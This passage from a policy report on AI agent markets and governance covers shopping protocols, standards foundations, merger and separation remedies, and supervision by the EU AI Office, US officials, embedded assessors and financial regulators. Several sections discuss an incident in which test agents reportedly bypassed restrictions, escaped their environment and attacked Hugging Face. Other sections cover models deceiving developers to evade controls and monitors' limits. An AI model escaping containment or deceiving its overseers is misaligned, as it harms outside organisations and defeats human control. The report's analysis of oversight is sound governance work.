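In both systems the shop remains the seller, so it still ships the goods and handles returns. Under OpenAI's protocol, the agent opens a checkout with the shop, updates it when the user chooses a delivery option, and completes it with a payment token. The token works only for a particular shop and up to a set amount, which limits the damage if someone steals it. Under Google's protocol, the shop publishes a description of what it supports, which the agent reads to learn which steps it can take.

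Google's protocol was founded by a wider group of companies, which gives retailers some influence over its development. But Walmart and Target have different interests from a small bookshop, and a group of large companies can write rules that suit its members. OpenAI's protocol had fewer founders, and one of them, OpenAI, runs the agent that most shops want to reach. Stripe also endorsed Google's protocol at its launch, which suggests some companies expect both protocols to survive.

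An open-source licence lets anyone copy and change a standard, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to accept the new version. If a group of shops publishes a version of OpenAI's protocol without a rule it dislikes, the shops can't use that version to sell through ChatGPT unless OpenAI supports it. Without changing the published standard, the owner of a popular agent can also require shops to pass its own approval process, charge for completed purchases, or make its agent work best with optional features that only its partners provide.

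Publishing a system's code may not be enough to keep a market open. Anyone can copy Android's basic code, and Kleidermacher and Liderman describe it as the most open mobile operating system in the world. The Commission still had to order Google to give Gemini's rivals access to features that Gemini could already use.

The Autorité de la concurrence warns that a company controlling the standard for agent shopping could impose its rules on the whole market, including newcomers who had no part in writing them. It also warns that if several companies promote incompatible standards, the market could fragment and small shops would have to pay for more than one connection. The authority recommends that companies develop these standards together through an open process, without letting a dominant firm gain excessive influence, and that the standards themselves be as open as security allows.

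The more general agent protocols have moved in this direction. In June 2025 Google gave A2A, which links agents to one another, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP, which links agents to tools, to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new branch of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic founded the branch with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and its first backers included Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

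The transfer matters because Anthropic can no longer revoke a competitor's right to use the MCP name, or sell the project to a competitor. OpenAI and Google had already adopted MCP before the transfer, so rivals can evidently agree on a standard when each gains from it. But a foundation is neutral only between its members. Large providers pay for much of it and employ many of the engineers with time to write specifications, so they may easily agree on a feature that suits them all but burdens small developers.

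A foundation could reduce this influence by limiting any one company's votes, reserving seats for small developers and users, and publishing its reasons for rejecting a proposal. It could also offer free tests that show whether a product follows the standard, so that no provider has to certify its competitors' products. These measures would take time, and delay can be dangerous when engineers need to repair a security flaw in a protocol that every agent uses. Companies could handle urgent repairs through a small technical team and leave changes that affect competition to the wider group.

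### Should one company own the agent and the phone?

Rules on access, portability and standards govern how a company behaves, and somebody has to check that it complies. Ownership rules are meant to change the company's incentives or prevent it from becoming so powerful.

Merger control is the most familiar of them. A regulator reviews a purchase before it happens and can block it or set conditions. US officials look partly at how much the purchase would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If companies with shares a and b merge, the increase is

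(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

In May 2026 a merger of Gemini and Claude would have added about 571 points to the concentration index (2 × 27.7 × 10.3). Under the US guidelines, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, so this one would have faced serious opposition. But a merger of ChatGPT with an assistant that had 1% of users would have added only about 93. A leading provider could therefore buy a promising newcomer while it is small without triggering the presumption, though officials could still challenge the purchase on other grounds.

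Partnerships can escape merger review. In March 2025 Britain's competition regulator decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Lower thresholds for reviewing stakes would catch more of the deals that the Autorité de la concurrence wants regulators to watch. They would also slow investment that young providers need, and could discourage founders who start companies only because they hope to sell them to larger ones.

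Merger control also comes too late to prevent the positions companies already hold. Google did not enter the agent market through acquisitions, and blocking its future ones would not remove Gemini from Android phones.

Separation would go further than an access order. The Open Markets Institute argues that the problem is large companies' ability to tie agents to their other products. If that is right, an access order leaves the cause in place, because the owner still gains by favouring its own agent and can look for new ways to do it. An independent Android company would have no such motive and would profit from working well with every popular agent, although it might still sell the default position to whoever paid most.

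The best-known precedent is the 1984 breakup of AT&T, the American telephone company. AT&T had to give up its local networks, which then had to connect all long-distance companies on equal terms. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to less than half by the late 1990s. The equal-access rule caused much of this decline, so the case supports using separation and access rules together.

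Courts have recently been more cautious. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He instead ordered the company to share some search data and banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for Gemini.

Defenders of integration reply that it lowers prices. Suppose nobody would pay $10 a month for an agent, and each dollar off the price attracts another million subscribers. Running the model costs $2 per subscriber. A company that owns both the model and the agent earns most by charging $6, which brings in 4 million people. Now suppose a model company sells to a separate agent company, and neither has a competitor. The model company earns most by charging the agent company $6 per subscriber, and the agent company then earns most by charging subscribers $8. Only 2 million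 people subscribe, and the two companies together earn $12 million a month instead of $16 million.

The example depends on a lack of competition. If many agent companies used the same model, they would undercut one another until the price was close to $6, as it was under single ownership. Separation is therefore most likely to raise prices where few rivals are ready to enter, which is a reason to open access before separation.

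Integration may also make agents safer, as Google argues against the Android order. The maker of the phone's operating system can watch for attacks across the whole device and block a dangerous agent quickly. If different companies own the phone software, the model and the agent, each may blame the others after an accident. But an integrated company can also use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. Separate companies could share information about attacks under a contract, as banks and card networks do with fraud, though probably more slowly than colleagues in one firm.

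Separation would also affect some providers much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic own neither a phone operating system nor a large office suite, so the rule would mostly weaken their competitors. Separation would not directly reduce measured concentration, because if Gemini became an independent company with the same users, it would add as much to the concentration index as before. Any fall would come later, as people chose agents without the influence of a built-in one.

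A government could also buy a stake in a provider. This might give the public part of the profits and some say in whether the company could be sold to a rival. If the shares were newly issued, the money could pay for computers. This is one of the few ways an ownership rule could help a small provider with its running costs. How much say a government gets depends on the terms. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel but accepted no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Its "golden share" in US Steel, by contrast, lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad.

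Public stakes may weaken the other rules, because the state profits from the company it regulates. Suppose a government owns 10% of a provider worth $1 trillion, and a new access rule would let in competitors and reduce the provider's value by 5%. The government would lose $5 billion on its shares by enforcing the rule. A stake with voting rights would also give officials a way to influence agents that millions of people use. An independent public fund without voting rights would reduce that influence, but it would have little power to keep the market open.

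## Who could supervise agents that many depend on?

Rules that open the market give customers alternatives, but somebody still has to notice when an agent is doing harm and be able to stop it. Most regulation gives this task to the firm that uses the technology. A bank, for example, is responsible for its staff and computers because lawmakers assume the bank knows what both are doing and controls them. Reed and colleagues argue that agents undermine this assumption because the model's provider has much of the knowledge and control.

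### What a bank cannot know about its own agent

Suppose a bank's agent starts recommending an unsuitable savings product. The model's provider may have known about the fault and kept it confidential for commercial reasons, or may have been as unaware of it as the bank. The fault may also arise only when the model is combined with the bank's data and software, in which case nobody could have found it before the agent was running.

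Regulators can still hold the user responsible for the result. The Dutch tax authority used automated scoring that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The agency blamed a poorly understood model, but the country's data protection authority rejected the excuse. But strict responsibility doesn't provide the missing knowledge, and it may discourage a firm from looking for it. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its agents closely collects evidence against itself, while one that hardly monitors them can plausibly claim ignorance.

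They want supervisors to monitor running agents instead of reviewing failures afterwards. Supervisors would have live access to logs, test results and documentation, a clear route for reporting problems upwards, and possibly the authority to suspend an agent. Supervisors would need AI to read so much material. The Mills Review, a 2026 study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), recommended that the FCA develop such a system, partly to find faults that affect many firms before any single firm can see the pattern.

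Reed and colleagues would also extend the rules to suppliers. The FCA already does this indirectly for outsourced computing. A bank must make sure that its supplier discloses developments that could affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives it access to data and premises. Suppliers that want banks as customers now offer contracts with these terms. AI providers may resist similar promises because they cannot predict everything an agent will do. Reed and colleagues suggest judging agents by whether they perform at least as well as a person in the same situation. Microsoft, which sells agents and the cloud services they run on, helped to fund their research.

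Live supervision has a practical limit because serious faults are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are seriously wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, about 1,000 of them false. The bank's staff would have to check about 112 alarms for every fault they found. This work may also get harder, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

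Several institutions already supervise providers or are preparing to. They differ in what they can see, whether they can stop an agent, who appoints and pays them, and what they can do about a provider that is too important to switch off.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers it gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access, which may include the source code. If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

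Lawyers disagree about how strong this last power is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict models and can go no further than fines. The European Commission says it can request measures including restriction, withdrawal and recall. The two views are closer than they sound, because the Office cannot itself switch off a model and depends on the provider to carry out the request.

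The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in its latest quarter. If it took in that much every quarter for a year, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or about five days of spending at its recent rate. That is a large fine, but a company might choose to pay it if it expected to lose more by withdrawing its best model.

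No provider appoints or pays the Office's staff. The panel of scientists that advises them has similar protection. Under rules the European Commission (2025) adopted, the panel's members must be independent of every provider, and the Commission pays them for the work it requests. But the Office is small for its task. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the research group Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

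So far the Office has mostly asked questions. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if these fail. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had attacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. One of the Office's questions was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

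The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, or in January if they are delayed, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

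The companies could argue that their experiments were exempt from the AI Act, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. A company that planned to keep its experiment in the laboratory could therefore argue that the attack was an accident rather than a real-world test.

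Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that this reading would create a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent left a controlled environment. The Commission says a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it will judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, thinks companies need more legal certainty than that. He wants lawmakers to update the Act if the exemption covers such cases.

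The Commission's reading has serious arguments behind it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds four ways the Act could apply to models that a company uses only internally, though it also sets out objections based on the research exemptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that companies cannot assume an unreleased model is outside the Act. It quotes OpenAI's finding that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. A wide exemption could therefore put that model beyond the Office's reach.

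A very narrow exemption would also hinder research, because researchers need to try out unfinished models and a small laboratory could not prepare a full set of compliance documents for every experiment. Regulators could balance oversight and research by setting rules for how companies contain their tests and leaving the details of each experiment to the companies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may take a similar approach by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

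### Early access in the United States

The US government tries to examine models before their release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days in advance. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

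The argument rests on two later events. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen a rival lose its two best models in an evening has good reason to treat a government request as a condition of release. Still, if this is a licensing system, it lacks the protections that a licensing law would normally give applicants, such as stated requirements, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal.

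The US government can act much faster than the AI Office. The order against Anthropic took effect within hours, whereas the Commission had not opened a formal investigation more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. But this speed came with less openness. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test or whether they treat all companies alike.

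The framework also depends on officials who answer to the president. In the separate dispute over Claude at the Pentagon, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, so companies may reasonably worry that officials will use early access for political ends. Access 30 days before release is also late if a company has already used the model internally for months.

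### Assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders now work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

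These assessors may be able to see more than any regulator. After the Hugging Face attack, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed questions that the public could not answer from OpenAI's first statement, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether anyone had noticed similar behaviour before. An assessor who can talk to engineers and read internal records could look for the answers before an accident happens.

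Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but those examiners work for a public agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot send them away. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and have no power to stop an agent, so they can apply pressure mainly by publishing what they find or by leaving. METR has accepted free model access and computing credits from AI companies but has traditionally refused payment for its evaluations, which makes it more independent than a paid auditor. It still needs the companies' permission to do its work.

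Even official examiners can fail, as they did in the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Assessors who spend years beside a company's engineers may come to share their assumptions. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a method that misses a fault at one may miss it at the other. A public body could reduce these problems by choosing several assessors, rotating them between companies and paying them from a levy on all large providers.

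### Rules borrowed from finance

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when thousands of banks moved their computing to a few cloud companies. These companies are not banks, so banking rules did not apply to them directly. Britain responded with a critical third parties regime, which took effect in 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure in its services could "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system".

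A designated supplier must manage its operational risks and send the regulators a self-assessment every year. It must also test how it would cope with severe disruption, rehearse its response, and report serious incidents to the regulators and the firms affected. The Bank of England and the financial regulators review its performance annually. Reed and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year. They think all the leading model suppliers will become candidates once British finance depends on them.

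The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) works in a similar way. European financial authorities consider how many important institutions depend on a supplier, what they use it for, and how easily they could replace it. Once the authorities designate a supplier as critical, one of them leads its oversight, can inspect its premises, and charges it for the cost. The first list, from November 2025, contained 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The authorities could therefore examine many of the computers that financial agents run on, but had no direct oversight of two of the main model suppliers.

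Both regimes were designed to keep services running, so a provider could pass every test of resilience while its agents gave a million customers the same bad advice. Reed and colleagues worry in particular that agents at different firms could adopt the same strategy, such as selling the same asset at once, without any agreement between the firms. The UK parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended stress tests specifically for AI, which could show what would happen in that case.

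Supervision is also harder when the provider is foreign. Britain may want to supervise an American provider whose own government objects, and if every country adds its own rules, the provider may face contradictory demands. Reed and colleagues think cooperation is easier in finance, where regulators already coordinate worldwide, than in areas such as online speech. They also doubt that regulators have the expertise to find system-wide risks in the reports they receive, and suggest that the large providers might have to do this analysis themselves. That would use the providers' knowledge, but a provider has little reason to conclude that its own success creates the risk.

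### Names and records for agents

All these bodies supervise companies, but a website owner who encounters an unknown agent may not know which company to contact. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address, and they list standards for agent identity among the things still missing.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems to fill such gaps. One is an identifier that could link each agent to its provider and to a person or company that accepts responsibility for it. When the traveller's agent visits the airline's site, it would present its identifier with a digital signature that other agents cannot forge. The airline could then check whether the agent has passed any safety tests or caused earlier incidents. If the agent misbehaved, the airline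 could block only that agent and would have less reason to ban all personal agents.

Identifiers become more useful with activity records, which show what an agent did, which tools it used and whose instructions it followed. An investigator could trace a wrong booking back through several agents to the one that introduced the mistake. Chan and colleagues also propose ways to undo an agent's actions, such as a period in which a bank can reverse the agent's payments. Some harms, such as the leak of a medical file, cannot be reversed.

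The same records would reveal a lot about the user. The traveller's agent may know her trips, purchases and doctor's appointments, and a single registry that linked them all would tempt hackers, advertisers and governments. She could use a different identifier on each website, and the registry would reveal the connection only under a court order. The detailed records could stay with her or her provider, while the registry kept only a fingerprint, a short code computed from each record. If someone altered a record, its fingerprint would no longer match.

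A single registry would also concentrate control. Its operator could shut an agent out of every participating website by deleting one entry, charge fees that small developers could not afford, or give in to a government that wanted certain agents removed. People who run open-weight models on their own computers might have nobody to vouch for them. If most websites refused agents without an identifier, these users might have to move to a large provider.

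The web has already had a failure of this kind. Browsers check a website's identity through certificates, which a limited number of companies issue. In 2011, hackers broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, but the Dutch government also used its certificates, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace them. Several registries with a common format would make it easier to drop one that had failed. But someone would have to decide which registries to trust, and on the web, the makers of browsers and operating systems largely make that decision.

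### When must a company report an incident?

Supervisors also need to hear about failures they did not see. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that in the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI told the Office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required that report but may not require one for future incidents.

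California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws with the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the definition covers the Hugging Face attack. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

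Each part of the fourth category is open to dispute. The agents bypassed their restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, but not to provoke a real attack. The attack caused little financial damage and no injuries, so its connection to a future catastrophe is hard to prove. A company would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly to find out whether it had to be reported, although reports are meant to start such investigations.

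Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. This requirement would also cover models that a company uses only internally. To limit the burden, most reports could be brief and periodic, with more detail at the regulator's request. They also want regulators to have investigative powers, because existing laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary.

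A wider duty could make companies less willing to look for problems. Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator then generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for early reports of near misses while still punishing a company that hides an incident. The regulator would also have to share what it learned, because others can't act on a warning that stays in one state agency's files.

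### Providers too important to switch off

The supervisors described above have different options when they find a dangerous fault in an agent that many people depend on:

| Supervisor | Strongest step | Milder steps |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Request a recall, with a fine for refusal | Require safeguards or make a provider's promises binding |
| US Commerce Department | Use export controls to force a withdrawal | Ask for a limited release |
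| Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Publish their findings | Raise concerns privately |
| UK financial regulators | Bar a designated supplier from serving financial firms | Limit some of its services or criticise it publicly |
| EU financial supervisors | Make banks stop using a supplier, as a last resort | Issue recommendations or fine it daily for withholding information |

Milder steps would work best if they targeted a fault precisely. Suppose an agent sometimes pays the wrong person, and 5% of its tasks involve a payment. If a supervisor required human approval for every payment, the other 95% of tasks could continue as before. The supervisor could also make the provider return to an earlier version of the model, or stop it from taking on new customers until it had repaired the fault. The AI Office's power to demand safeguards seems broad enough for such measures, but providers have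 to prepare for them, for example by keeping an earlier version running and checking that customers' tools still work with it.

Banking law goes further: large banks must plan for their own failure, and the authorities can take over a failing bank and keep its essential services running. None of the supervisors in the table has a comparable power over an AI provider. A takeover might protect customers if a provider ran out of money, but the authorities would need engineers who could operate its models and contracts that kept its computers available. They would also gain direct control over millions of people's agents, so the power would need strict time limits and court review.

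Without a plan, users might cause the outage that a supervisor was trying to avoid. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them when they have reason to think the systems present a risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. If a thousand hospitals then learned of the same fault on the same morning, each might have to switch off its agents immediately. Regulators could prepare by asking a provider and a sample of its customers to withdraw one version of a model for an hour, and recording what stopped working.
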